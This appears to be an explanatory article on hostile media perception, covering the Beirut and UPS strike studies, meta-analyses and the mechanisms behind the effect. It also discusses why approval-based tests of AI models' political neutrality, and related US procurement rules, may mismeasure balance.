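# Hostile media perception and the limits of approval-based neutrality tests

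## What are hostile media perception and approval-based neutrality tests?

Hostile media perception is the tendency of people on opposing sides of a dispute to judge the same balanced content as biased against their own side. An approval-based neutrality test checks whether an AI system's answer to a political question is neutral. Researchers show the answer to people on opposing sides of the issue, collect their ratings, and count the answer as neutral if both sides accept it about equally. The test therefore relies on the judgment of committed people, and psychologists have known since the 1980s that such people often misjudge the news as biased against their side. As a result, both sides may rate a fair answer as unfair.

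### The main terms

In 1997 the Teamsters union went on strike against the parcel company UPS. *Hostile Media Perceptions* (Christen, Kannaovakun and Gunther, 2002) found that supporters of the union and supporters of the company each saw neutral news coverage as biased against their own side. Both groups were partisans, meaning people who hold a position on a disputed issue, whether or not it follows party lines. A striking driver and a depot manager could vote for the same candidate and still be opposing partisans about the strike. The finding goes back to *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (Vallone, Ross and Lepper, 1985), which studied television coverage of a massacre in Beirut. Many authors call it the hostile media effect, although *The Oxford Handbook of Political Communication* points out that it is a response of the audience, not something the media do to it.

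Slant is how far the content itself favours one side, regardless of how anyone sees it. An article that quotes five strikers and no manager, for example, leans towards the union. The distinction matters because complaints of bias are sometimes correct, and Vallone and colleagues conceded that the media are presumably "sometimes guilty as charged". A complaint is evidence about the person complaining only when the content is balanced or its slant is known.

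When content does lean, researchers look for relative hostile media perception, in which both sides agree which way it leans but each rates it as less favourable to itself than the other side does. For example, managers and strikers would both recognise a union newsletter as pro-union, but the managers would see it as more strongly so. Feldman (2011), in *Partisan Differences in Opinionated News Perceptions*, found this pattern in three online experiments with opinionated news. Partisans saw less bias in programmes they were disposed to agree with than non-partisans did, and much less than their opponents did.

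Biased assimilation is the opposite of hostile media perception: it is the tendency to read mixed evidence as supporting one's own view. The standard example is a 1979 experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it does not. Each group uncritically accepted the study that supported its view, found faults in the other, and became more polarised. When partisans rate a balanced AI answer, those who see it as hostile will mark it down, while those who assimilate it will find support in it and may well mark it up. Two opposing groups could then both approve of the same answer because each thinks it supports their side.

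The strength of either tendency depends partly on the reader's involvement and partly on source cues. Involvement is how much an issue matters to a person because of their values, group membership, emotions or the personal consequences. For example, a striker whose rent depends on the settlement is more involved than a customer waiting for a parcel. A source cue is information about who produced the content, such as a newspaper's name above an article or a note that an AI wrote it.

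### Asking about bias and asking about approval

Researchers usually measure hostile media perception with a directional bias scale. The most convenient version runs from 1 (strongly biased against us) through 5 (fair and impartial) to 9 (strongly biased in favour of us). Vallone and colleagues gave all viewers a scale from 1 (strongly biased against Israel) to 9 (strongly biased in favour of Israel). These ratings can be converted to the "us" version by leaving the pro-Israeli viewers' ratings unchanged and subtracting each pro-Arab viewer's rating from 10, so that a 7 becomes a 3. On the "us" version, hostile media perception in its strict form means that both groups' average ratings of balanced content fall below 5.

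The relative form looks different on the same scale. Suppose an editorial argues for gun control, and 9 means strongly biased in favour of gun control. Supporters of gun control give it an average of 6 and opponents an average of 8. Both groups think it favours gun control, but opponents rate the bias two points higher. After conversion, the supporters' average is still 6 and the opponents' is 2. The two averages don't establish the editorial's actual position, which could be 6, 8, somewhere between them or outside that range.

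An approval question doesn't record which side a participant thinks an answer favors. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026), participants read an AI answer and rated their agreement with "I approve of this AI response" on a five-step scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The researchers scored the steps as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, then averaged them within each side of the issue to get that side's approval score. The approval gap is one side's score minus the other's. The score can differ from the share of people who approve. A group scores 0.75 if every member ticks "agree", but also if half tick "strongly agree" and half tick the middle option, in which case only half approve. The researchers' proposed standard, maximum equal approval, picks out the answer with the highest approval that both sides can give equally.

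The two scales can give conflicting results for the same reader, since the ideal score is in the middle of the bias scale but at the top of the approval scale. A reader who thinks an answer favors their side, and enjoys it, might give it an 8 for bias and full approval. Another might find the answer even-handed, a 5, and disapprove because it is dull or gets a statistic wrong. The clearest example is a refusal to answer, which Stray and colleagues observe may have no slant and still get less approval than a better answer would. Researchers therefore cannot treat low approval as a report of hostile bias without also asking why the reader disapproved.

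A group mean of 5 on the bias scale might come from people who all think the content is fair, or from a group split evenly between ratings of 1 and 9, so a researcher needs the spread of the ratings as well as the mean.

### Why there is no answer key

The systems under test are large language models, programs that write text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Developers first train the model on a vast body of writing and then adjust it, often using human judgements of sample answers, until it responds usefully to what people type. A tester can mark many of those responses right or wrong, such as a sum, the date of a treaty or a piece of code. But there is no answer key for "Should abortion be legal?" Two people may accept the same medical and legal facts and still reach opposite conclusions, because they give different weight to the woman's freedom and to the moral status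 of the fetus.

Stray and colleagues tested policy questions that depend on values, such as whether one favours carbon taxes, and left out factual ones, such as whether the climate is changing. Facts and values are harder to separate within an actual answer. A tester can check the claims about emissions and fuel prices that a paragraph on carbon taxes will probably contain, but not whether the benefit is worth the cost.

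Political neutrality has no answer key, so researchers have tested language models against other reference points. Some give a model a political questionnaire and measure how far its score falls from zero, while others compare its opinions with the public's. Stray and colleagues object that nobody has argued that either reference point is neutral. The zero point depends on which questions the questionnaire's designers chose, and a model that matched national opinion on a question that splits 70 to 30 would be unlikely to satisfy the 30 percent. Most of these tests are also multiple choice, whereas people ask chatbots open questions and get paragraphs back. These problems make it appealing to ask people who disagree about an issue to judge the model's answers instead.

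### Who wants a certificate of neutrality

A company that sells a general-purpose assistant has a commercial reason to want it to be neutral, since its customers include people of every political persuasion. Another reason is concern about political influence. Stray and colleagues cite experiments in which conversations with a language model changed people's political attitudes, in one case without any intent to persuade. Their own case for neutrality comes from conflict mediation, where a mediator stays neutral to keep the trust of both parties. On this view, one information source that everyone trusts is better than several rival sources, each with its own following. They argue that some widely used AI systems should be neutral, but not that all of them should be.

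The most concrete demand has come from the United States government as a customer. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which directs federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". Under "truth-seeking", models must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", they must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", and developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into the outputs unless a user prompts those judgements or can readily see them. The order applies only to federal purchasing and states that the government should be hesitant to regulate models in the private market.

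This rule is as much about developers' intentions and disclosures as about answers. A vendor can meet the neutrality principle by being open about its model's ideological judgements, for instance by disclosing its evaluations or the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). A vendor that breaches the contract and does not fix the breach can lose the contract and have to pay for taking the model out of service. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideological dogma, and includes the concepts of systemic racism and unconscious bias in it. People who think those concepts simply describe the world would hardly accept the order's definition of neutrality as impartial.

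The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that instructs agencies on purchasing, followed on 11 December 2025 with memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). It restates the neutrality principle without the reference to diversity, equity and inclusion. Agencies must ask every vendor of a language model for an acceptable use policy, technical summaries (model, system or data cards), guidance for users, and a channel for feedback on outputs that violate the principles. They may also ask for the vendor's own bias evaluations and the methods behind them, such as testing pairs of prompts on political topics. The memo does not prescribe a test or set a pass mark. Hickok (2026) criticised it for letting vendors evaluate themselves.

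By late 2026 the order and the memo were both in force, though the memo will lapse in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. The Department of Energy (2026) made the guidance mandatory in its purchasing in May. In a memo of 20 October, the Pentagon told acquisition leaders that compliance was mandatory and gave them template contract language (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the government, moved somewhat in the opposite direction. Its new clause took effect on 19 October, with formal rulemaking still to follow (the law firm Wiley, 2026, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*). *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the clause mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles", along with an earlier ban on embedding partisan judgements,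 and asks for "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity. The government keeps the right to run automated assessments for bias and for "unsolicited ideological content".

Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected to that last phrase in Will's *‘Hallelujah’* (2026), saying that ideological content "could mean very different things to different people". The reporting channels raise a similar problem. OMB requires agencies to let their staff report outputs that violate the principles, but Vallone and colleagues explained long ago why even a large number of complaints is weak evidence. Satisfied partisans seldom write in, and while some who complain are right, others are applying pressure in the hope of better treatment.

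### Balanced content, perceived balance and trust

Certifying a model as neutral could mean that its content is balanced, that readers perceive it as balanced, or that people trust it. Balanced content is a property of the text, so once someone has decided what balance requires, a tester can check for it without consulting partisans, by counting the arguments given for each side or checking whether the model treats mirror-image requests alike. Perceived balance is how balanced readers judge the text to be, which the directional bias scale measures. Trust is whether people would rely on the source, including in future cases where they cannot check its claims.

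Balance, perceived balance and trust can each occur without the others. In hostile media perception, partisans do not see balanced content as balanced. In the relative form, the favoured side may see a slanted answer as nearly fair. People who distrust AI in general may find an answer even-handed and still decline to rely on the system that wrote it. People can also trust someone who is openly partial. Stray and colleagues mention "insider-partial" mediators, who sometimes help to settle a conflict despite having close ties to it.

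It therefore matters whether a test measures an answer's content or readers' reactions to it. According to Stray and colleagues, the bias evaluations that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic publish of their own models do not use human ratings, so they can measure at most content. The automated assessments in the GSA clause have the same limit. The survey by Stray and colleagues measures readers' reactions. Besides approval, it asked participants how far they agreed with statements about the answer's bias, its fairness, its summary of the issue and its inclusion of their own view, and about whether they trusted the model and would use it again. Agreement with all of these rose and fell together so closely that the researchers treat them as signs of one underlying attitude. The approval score is therefore a consistent measure of something, but it is hard to tell from the survey whether readers approved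 of an answer because it was fair or called it fair because they approved of it.

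## Do opposing partisans judge the same report as biased against them?

In October 1980, *Time* magazine ran an article about Ronald Reagan, who was campaigning for president against Jimmy Carter. One reader called it "a slick hatchet job" in a letter to the magazine. Another asked why the magazine hadn't just endorsed Reagan. Vallone and colleagues reprinted both letters in their 1985 paper because the readers saw opposite biases in the same article, so at least one of them had misjudged it. Two letters are only an anecdote, and the researchers' first attempts to find the same disagreement more systematically had mixed results.

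### The 1980 election

In a telephone survey of 160 registered voters three days before the 1980 US presidential election, 66% said the media had generally been fair and impartial. Among those who saw partiality, 89% thought it worked against their own candidate. Within this group, 83% of Carter's supporters said the media had favoured Reagan, 96% of Reagan's supporters said they had favoured Carter, and 88% of the supporters of a third candidate, John Anderson, saw a bias against Anderson. The percentages for each candidate come from small groups, since at most about 54 of the 160 voters saw any partiality.

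Another weakness of the survey, which the researchers acknowledged, was that each voter judged whatever coverage he or she had happened to see. Perhaps the satisfied voters had mostly read articles that favoured their candidate, and the dissatisfied ones more even-handed coverage.

After the election the researchers therefore gave Carter and Reagan supporters specific newspaper and magazine articles to rate. The supporters showed no general tendency to see the articles as biased against their candidate rather than for him. Few of them felt strongly about either man, and the campaign no longer mattered to most of them. The result disappointed the researchers, but it showed them that hostile media perception would not always occur and suggested that their style of questioning did not produce the pattern by itself.

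### The Beirut study

Two years later, Vallone and colleagues studied stronger partisans. In September 1982, after Israeli forces had moved into West Beirut, Lebanese Christian militiamen massacred civilians in the refugee camps of Sabra and Chatila. American television news ran long reports on the killings and on how far Israel was responsible. In the six weeks that followed, the researchers recruited 144 Stanford students, some from introductory psychology classes and some from pro-Arab and pro-Israeli student associations. Of these, 68 described themselves as generally pro-Israeli, 27 as generally pro-Arab, and 49 as neutral or mixed. The two partisan groups already disagreed about who was to blame, with the pro-Israeli students assigning Israel 22% of the responsibility on average and the pro-Arab students assigning it 57%.

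All the students watched the same 36-minute tape of six news segments from NBC, ABC and CBS. They watched in groups of six to twelve, usually with all three camps in the room. The experimenters generally did not know who held which view, except for eight students whom the experimenter had recruited straight after a meeting of a campaign group, the Committee for Justice in the Middle East. The students then filled in a questionnaire, and the table below gives their average answers.

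| Question | Pro-Israeli | Neutral or mixed | Pro-Arab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall treatment of Israel (1 = biased against, 5 = fair, 9 = biased in favour) | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| Standards applied to Israel (1 = higher than for other countries, 7 = lower) | 2.1 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Attention to Israel's role (1 = too much, 9 = not enough) | 2.9 | 3.9 | 5.9 |
| Editors' personal views (1 = anti-Israel, 9 = pro-Israel) | 3.8 | 4.2 | 6.9 |
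| References to Israel: favourable / unfavourable | 16% / 57% | 19% / 54% | 42% / 26% |
| Neutral viewers who would become more negative towards Israel | 68% | 65% | 37% |

When asked about overall treatment, each group thought the tape favoured its opponents, and the two groups' averages fell on opposite sides of the fair point. Converted to a scale on which low numbers mean "biased against us", the averages are 2.9 for the pro-Israeli students and 3.3 for the pro-Arab students. This is hostile media perception in its strict form. Both groups also believed that the people behind the programmes held personal views opposed to their own.

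The row about references is perhaps the most striking, because counting favourable references takes much less judgment than deciding whether a programme was fair. Two people with different views of what Israel deserved could agree about what a programme contained and still disagree about its fairness, but these students also disagreed about the content. The pro-Israeli students reported more than three references unfavourable to Israel for every favourable one, while the pro-Arab students reported more favourable references than unfavourable ones. The researchers concluded that the groups had perceived or remembered the tape differently as well as holding it to different standards.

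Each group also expected the coverage to turn undecided viewers against its side. According to Christen and colleagues, Perloff (1989) later tested a similar expectation by showing news footage of the war in Lebanon to pro-Israeli partisans, pro-Arab partisans and nonpartisan students. The footage did not change the nonpartisans' attitudes towards either Israel or the Palestine Liberation Organization.

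Partisans who thought they knew more about the conflict tended to see more bias against their own side, so the gap between the two groups was wider among those who felt better informed. Before the screening, students had rated their knowledge of the massacre and its background. Vallone and colleagues calculated the correlation (*r*) between these ratings and perceived bias, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relationship. Scored so that a positive value links greater knowledge with more perceived bias against the student's own side, *r* was .31 among pro-Israeli students and .41 among pro-Arab students.

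These are self-ratings, and students who rated themselves as knowledgeable may simply have been opinionated. The researchers also gave students a 16-item factual quiz, which showed the same pattern but generally weaker results. They put little weight on it because some of the answers scored as correct were disputed. They also could not cleanly separate knowledge from emotional involvement, since students who rated themselves high on one tended to rate themselves high on the other (*r* = .74). However, perceived bias was more closely related to knowledge than to involvement, so knowledge was probably not just a stand-in for strong feeling.

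### Which side was right about the coverage?

The two groups' ratings could not both be accurate, but the ratings alone do not show that both were wrong. The tape might have been slanted against Israel, in which case the pro-Israeli students judged it well and only the pro-Arab students saw hostility that wasn't there. Vallone and colleagues chose the six segments because they were the most detailed and had the most film footage. They did not test the segments for balance, and they left the content analysis to others.

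The neutral students, who might seem the obvious judges of fairness, gave an average rating of 3.8, much closer to the pro-Israeli students' 2.9 than to the pro-Arab students' 6.7. They were also closer to the pro-Israeli group on every other measure, and did not differ significantly from it on the share of favourable references, the predicted effect on neutral viewers or the editors' personal views. *The Oxford Handbook of Political Communication* says the neutral viewers found the coverage relatively balanced. This overstates the balance, since their average was more than a point below "fair".

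Vallone and colleagues did not treat the neutral students as the standard of truth, for two reasons. First, American public opinion had generally favoured Israel over its Arab opponents, so self-described neutrals might have leaned towards Israel without realising it. Second, the neutral students disagreed among themselves. Only those who knew relatively little about the conflict thought the coverage was biased against Israel. Those who knew about as much as a typical partisan gave ratings midway between those of the two partisan groups.

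The researchers therefore concluded only that both partisan groups saw a degree of bias against their side that was not apparent to more neutral viewers, who were "not necessarily more accurate or discerning". The same caution applies to calibrating a neutrality test with uncommitted raters. People may call themselves neutral because they have weighed both sides, because they know little about the dispute, or because the prevailing opinion around them feels like the middle.

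### A replication with a balanced article

In their study of the 1997 UPS strike, Christen and colleagues dealt with this problem by using an article designed to be balanced. They compiled the two-page article from published reports and formatted it to look like an Associated Press story clipped from the *Los Angeles Times*. They gave the company and the union roughly equal space on the two main issues, full-time jobs and pensions, and put each side's view first equally often. In a trial run with 20 students, those who were neutral about both parties saw the article as unbiased.

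The researchers then sent the article to UPS managers and Teamsters during the two weeks after negotiators had announced a tentative settlement but before union members voted on it. They received completed questionnaires from 84 managers and 51 Teamsters. Readers rated the article's bias towards each party separately, from −5 (biased against) through 0 (not biased) to 5 (biased in favour). The managers' ratings averaged 1.2 for bias towards the Teamsters and −1.0 for bias towards UPS. The Teamsters' averages were nearly the reverse, at −1.1 and 1.1. A comparison group of 54 students who sided with neither party averaged 0.4 and −0.4, neither significantly different from zero.

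This is better evidence than the Beirut study that both sides can be wrong at once, because there is independent reason to think the article was balanced. It isn't conclusive, though. The trial had only twenty students, and only about half of the 100 Teamsters who had agreed to take part returned the questionnaire. The researchers suspected that the union's internal politics had discouraged some of them, since the local officers who endorsed the study supported one of two rival leaders. The averages are also modest, at roughly one point out of five, so many readers on both sides must have thought the article close to fair.

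Having a preference was not enough to make the students see hostility, as was also the case with Carter and Reagan supporters after the 1980 election. Some of the 122 students recruited had mild sympathies for the company or the union, and they tended to see the article as friendly to their side. Those who favoured the Teamsters rated its bias towards the Teamsters at 0.67, and those who favoured UPS rated its bias towards UPS at 0.94. The differences were in the direction of biased assimilation, but they were not statistically significant and may be due to chance.

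### The average size of the difference

A single study is a poor guide to how large the difference usually is, because some groups show a strong difference and others show none. Hansen and Kim's 2011 meta-analysis combined the results of 34 studies and found an average correlation of *r* = .296 between the side people were on and the bias they perceived. By this estimate, people's side of the issue accounts for about 9% of the variation in their ratings (the square of the correlation).

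Krismer's (2020) master's thesis at the University of Vienna, *The Hostile Media Effect*, took a stricter approach. Krismer registered the analysis plan in advance, which makes it harder to adjust the method to suit the results. The analysis included only studies in which both sides judged the same specified content on a scale that allowed them to report bias in either direction. Of 1,160 records, 23 studies met these conditions and supplied enough statistics. They yielded 46 effects, averaging *g* = 0.67 (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 0.93).

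*g* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual ratings spread around their average. In the UPS study, the managers' average rating of bias towards the Teamsters was 2.3 points higher than the Teamsters' own, and the standard deviation was about 1.6 points. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation gives a little under 1.5. Krismer's figure, after a small correction for sample size, is 1.46.

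An average of 0.67 means that opposing groups' ratings typically differ by two thirds of a standard deviation. If the ratings follow a bell curve and one person is picked at random from each side, there is about a 68% chance that each will rate the content as less favourable to their own side than the other does, compared with 50% by chance alone. The tendency is clear across groups, but many partisans do not show it.

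Krismer had several objections to Hansen and Kim's earlier meta-analysis. To look for the causes of differences between studies, Hansen and Kim used a method that gives small studies as much weight as large ones. They also did not report a standard transformation that researchers recommend for averaging correlations. More important here, they combined studies that had measured different things, including two kinds that Krismer excluded. Some were surveys about media coverage in general, in which a Republican and a Democrat may have different newspapers in mind and both may be right about them. Others measured how much bias people saw but not in which direction.

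Despite these differences, the two estimates are close. A correlation of .296 corresponds to a *g* of about 0.62 for groups of equal size. Krismer regarded the overall effect as apparently replicated. That is reasonable, but 12 of the 23 studies were also in the earlier analysis, so the second estimate is not an independent check on the first.

### Why the average can mislead

The 46 effects range from −0.49 to 2.24. A negative value means that each side judged the content more favourable to itself than its opponents did. Eighteen of the effects were not statistically significant, and the one at −0.49 was significant in the unexpected direction. The largest, 2.24, comes from the 1985 Beirut study, which is the best-known demonstration but also the least typical. At that size, about 94% of random pairs of opponents would differ in the hostile direction. The second largest, 2.08, comes from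 a study in Singapore, where, according to *The Oxford Handbook of Political Communication*, people know that the government controls the press.

Krismer estimated that sampling error, the chance differences between one sample of readers and another, accounted for less than 8% of the variation in the results. About 13% came from differences between effects within the same study, and about 80% from differences between studies. Most of the variation therefore reflects who took part, what they read, or how the researchers measured bias. Krismer tested several possible explanations, including involvement, the size of the apparent audience and the quality of the study, but only the year of publication made a significant difference.

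Newer studies found smaller effects, with *g* falling by about 0.06 a year. Another decade at that rate would remove most of the average effect, so the trend can hardly be a reliable forecast. It also depends on unevenly spaced studies, since the only one in the analysis from before 2001 is the 1985 Beirut study. Such declines are common in research, where early results are often extreme, and Krismer did not establish the cause of this one.

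A meta-analysis can also exaggerate an effect if studies that find it are published and studies that don't are not. Krismer ran four statistical tests for this publication bias and found no sign of it. One test checks whether suspiciously many of the significant results only just passed the threshold, and most had passed it comfortably. Another checks whether small studies report larger effects than big ones, as they would if small studies were published only when they happened to find large effects. However, Krismer warned against relying too heavily on these tests, because many of the 46 effects came from preliminary checks or secondary questions in papers about something else, so their size would have had little influence on whether a journal accepted the paper.

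Excluding studies with missing statistics may have raised the average more than publication bias did. Krismer had to leave out a 1994 experiment by Giner-Sorolla and Chaiken because it did not report the necessary statistics. Christen and colleagues say that the experiment's attempt to reproduce the pattern on the issue of abortion gave "weak and inconsistent results".

There is also a limit to what *g* measures. It records how far apart the two sides' ratings are, and says nothing about whether each side thought the content was against it. A large value can arise when one group sees extreme bias and the other sees none. To distinguish the strict form from the relative form, Krismer checked whether the two group averages fell on opposite sides of the midpoint of the scale. The 23 effects where they did had an average of 0.83, and the 22 where they fell on the same side had an average of 0.35.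 (One effect of exactly zero fitted neither group.)

The difference was not statistically significant after Krismer adjusted for the number of tests, so it doesn't establish that balanced content provokes the stronger reaction. The sorting would also tend to produce a difference, because the further apart two averages are, the more likely the midpoint is to lie between them. Krismer also did not assess how balanced the content was, so the higher figure is not an estimate for balanced reports. It includes two negative effects, where each side's average placed the content on its own side.

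### News that openly takes sides

Much political content makes no attempt at balance, and for that content only the relative form can reasonably be expected. *Partisan Differences in Opinionated News Perceptions* reported that viewers in general could tell that opinionated television programmes were more biased than ordinary news, but partisans still differed over how biased the programmes were. Feldman called this pattern a "bias against bias".

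Viewers disagreed more sharply about the host than about the story. One explanation in *The Oxford Handbook of Political Communication* is that there is little to dispute about which side an openly opinionated story favours, whereas judging the host requires guessing at someone's character and motives. The *Handbook* also suggests that viewers may have been defending their own beliefs by discrediting the person who attacked those beliefs. If so, the low rating of the host would be a form of counter-argument, and "misperception" would not be quite the right word for it.

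The pattern does not appear in every comparison. The only effect that Krismer took from Feldman's paper was close to zero (0.02), although its confidence interval, from −0.46 to 0.50, allows for a moderate effect in either direction. In an experiment with 1,332 members of an American survey panel, which deliberately included many Democrats and Republicans, Kaufhold (2024) found that partisans rated content from the other side as hostile, but not the outlets, Fox News and MSNBC.

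### Studies since 2021

Krismer's search for studies ended in August 2019, and later work has confirmed the pattern in some settings and barely found it in others. A small American study, Litovsky's *(Mis)perception of bias in print media* (2021), used a topic close to the original one. Its 102 participants, recruited online, read a *New York Times* report of a knife attack on Israelis without being told which newspaper it came from. The side they said they supported was not significantly related to the bias they perceived.

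The sample explains much of this. Only 27 readers called themselves pro-Israel and only 10 pro-Palestinian. When they rated how important the conflict was to them, from 0 to 10, the two groups averaged just 4.2 and 3.6. Litovsky then tried a less direct measure of partisanship, how much readers blamed each side. The more they blamed Israel, the more they thought the article was biased against Palestinians. But those who blamed Palestinians more were not significantly more likely to see a bias against Israel. Only half of the expected pattern appeared, and only Litovsky had judged the article's balance.

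In *Hostile media perception affects news bias, but not news sharing intentions*, Lo Iacono and Dores Cruz (2022) report two larger preregistered experiments, with 817 and 819 participants. They showed Americans short, neutral reports and varied whether the reports were labeled Fox News or CNN. When the story was about a police officer killing a civilian, the more conservative participants were, the more bias they saw under the CNN label relative to the Fox label. The researchers found no significant difference of this kind when the story was about an officer saving a civilian's life.

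In the most recent extension, *The Hostile Misinformation Effect*, van Erkel, Hameleers and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,045 people in Germany, the Netherlands and Poland during the 2024 European Parliament elections about which parties they thought misinformation was targeting. People believed it targeted their own party much more often than the party they opposed. The study resembles the 1980 telephone survey more than the Beirut experiment, since the participants were not all judging the same material and some parties may really have been targeted more than others. Still, when supporters of two rival parties each say that theirs is the main target, at least one group must be mistaken. The belief was strongest among people who were interested in politics, identified strongly with their party, held more extreme views or were on the right.

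## Why do partisans see hostility in balanced content?

Researchers have proposed three main explanations for hostile media perception: selective recall, selective categorisation and different standards. A hypothetical paragraph from a local newspaper shows how they differ.

> The council will vote on Tuesday whether to close Mill Street to cars. In a nearby town, hospital admissions for asthma fell by a tenth after a similar closure. Shopkeepers there say their takings fell by a fifth. The council would review the closure after six months.

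Suppose that a supporter and an opponent of the closure both read this, and each calls it biased against their side.

In selective recall, people remember more of the hostile content because it stands out more. The next day, the supporter remembers mainly the shopkeepers' losses, and the opponent remembers mainly the asthma figure. Both details were in the article, but each reader now remembers it as mostly about the other side's case.

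In selective categorisation, both readers remember all four sentences but class them differently. The supporter reads the sentence about the six-month review as a hint that the council expects the scheme to fail, while the opponent reads it as a soothing promise meant to get the scheme through, so each counts it as a point for the other side. *The Oxford Handbook of Political Communication* traces this explanation to social judgement theory, which divides the opinions a person might meet into those they accept, those they reject and those they don't mind either way. Highly involved people reject a wider range of opinions, so a remark that a casual reader would pass over can seem hostile to them.

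When the readers apply different standards, they agree that the paragraph contains one point for the closure, one against, and a neutral remark about a review, but they disagree about what it should contain. The supporter thinks shopkeepers' own estimates don't belong beside hospital records. The opponent thinks one town's admissions prove nothing, whereas lost income is real. Each believes a fair report would have left out the other side's point, so each sees its inclusion as bias.

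### Separating perception from standards

Selective recall and selective categorisation are differences in perception, because the readers disagree about what the text contains. Vallone and colleagues designed their questionnaire on the Beirut coverage partly to test whether such differences fully explained the groups' disagreement about bias. If the groups disagreed only because they counted favourable and unfavourable references to Israel differently, a pro-Israeli and a pro-Arab student who perceived the same mixture of content should have agreed about how biased it was.

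The researchers tested this with an analysis of covariance, which estimates how far apart two groups' ratings would be if both groups had reported the same content. The groups still differed clearly in the overall bias they saw (*F*(1, 92) = 30.89, *p* < .001). *F* compares the variation between groups with the variation within them, and would be around 1 if only chance were involved. They also still differed over the standards the programmes applied to Israel, the attention they gave to its role, and the relative strength of the cases for and against it. Perception alone therefore could not explain the ratings. Vallone and colleagues compare the partisans to two sides who think the truth is black or white, and so both object to a grey account. The side that thinks the truth is black also sees the grey as nearly white, while the other side sees it as nearly black.

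However, the adjustment is only as good as the measure of perceived content. A percentage of favourable references doesn't record how damaging each reference seemed, or what impression the pictures made. If students' perceptions differed in ways the measure missed, some of the effect attributed to their standards would actually have come from those perceptions.

Vallone and colleagues thought that partisans on each side perceived the coverage differently, rather than merely setting different thresholds for counting a remark as favourable. Their reason was that each side expected neutral viewers to turn against it, although partisans would surely rather believe that neutral people will agree with them. The researchers could not tell where the difference in perception arose. Partisans might pay more attention when someone attacks their side, or they might remember the attack better because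 nobody answered it forcefully enough.

### Why later tests favoured selective categorisation

Giner-Sorolla and Chaiken (1994), in *The Causes of Hostile Media Judgments*, looked for the mechanism more directly. They recruited people on both sides of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and of the abortion issue, showed them television news coverage of both, and measured their memory of the coverage and their judgements of bias. Hostile judgements appeared mainly among partisans on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict.

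Participants tended to categorise specific items from the coverage as favourable to their own side, which worked against a hostile judgement of the whole. Their attitudes to the issue, together with their existing beliefs about media bias, accounted for the hostile judgements. Viewers could apparently find individual items favourable and still call the programme hostile, perhaps because they expected hostility from television news.

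Ten years later, Schmitt, Gunther and Liebhart (2004) compared the three explanations among supporters and opponents of genetically modified food and found the most support for selective categorisation. The *Handbook* groups their paper with two others, from 2006 and 2012, as more stringent tests that favoured this explanation, whereas the early studies had found evidence for different standards.

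A stricter test is needed because a mechanism can be real without producing the hostile ratings. Partisans may well have self-serving standards, but they should apply them to whatever they read. Gunther and Schmitt (2004), in *Mapping Boundaries of the Hostile Media Effect*, gave partisans on genetically modified food identical information as either a news story or a student essay. Both sides found the news story disagreeably biased. The hostile perception disappeared when the information appeared as an essay, and there was some evidence of biased assimilation. Different standards alone can't explain this change, because someone who thinks the other side's claims are worthless has the same reason to object to them in an essay. Selective categorisation explains it better, since a sentence that looks threatening in a newspaper may look harmless in a student's homework.

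Selective categorisation can fit opposite results, which is also a weakness. Partisans classified items as friendly in 1994 and as hostile in the later work, but the studies differed in both issue and medium, so it is hard to say which difference was responsible. Unless researchers can predict which way readers will classify an ambiguous sentence, selective categorisation identifies where partisans disagree but does not fully explain why.

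### The same people can show the opposite bias

Biased assimilation makes this harder to explain. In *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and selected 48 with strong, consistent views on capital punishment, half in favour and half against. Each student read about two fictitious studies with conflicting findings, along with criticisms of their methods, and then rated how well each study was conducted on a scale from −8 to 8.

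Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the procedure with 118 people online. The table gives the average quality ratings in both experiments.

| | Supporters, 1979 | Opponents, 1979 | Supporters, repeat | Opponents, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study finding deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 | 4.0 | −0.6 |
| Study finding no deterrence | −1.6 | −0.3 | 0.8 | 2.3 |

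In both experiments, each side preferred the study that agreed with it, by similar margins. Differences in effort may partly explain this preference. Edwards and Smith (1996) found in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* that people spend longer on arguments that conflict with their beliefs and try harder to refute them, and so judge them to be weaker.

The more famous claim, that mixed evidence drives the two sides further apart, is less well supported. The students in 1979 reported moving apart, as did the people in the repeat. But Guess and Coppock point out that everyone in the original experiment read the same mixture, so there was no comparison group. When they randomly assigned people to different amounts of evidence for and against, people on both sides moved in the direction of the evidence. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) also found that genuine polarisation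 after mixed evidence happens, but infrequently.

Partisans can find support for their side in mixed evidence, yet see hostility in mixed news. Vallone and colleagues argued that the first habit leads to the second. Someone who has spent years accepting friendly evidence and finding fault with the rest will come to believe that nearly all the good evidence is on their side, so a balanced report will look distorted. A supporter of the Mill Street closure can dismiss the shopkeepers' figures as weak, which is biased assimilation, and then blame the newspaper for printing weak figures.

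This explanation works when people judge evidence in one case and a report of the evidence in the other, but it doesn't explain the student essay, which contained exactly the same information as the news story. According to the *Handbook*, Gunther, Miller and Liebhart proposed in 2009 that hostile media perception and biased assimilation are "two ends of the same continuum". When a text seems likely to reach few people, readers compare it only with their own opinion and look for support. As its perceived reach grows, they worry about its influence on others, reject a wider range of remarks, and start to see neutral ones as hostile. On this account, the same process of classification produces both effects, depending on the circumstances.

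### When a complaint of bias is reasonable

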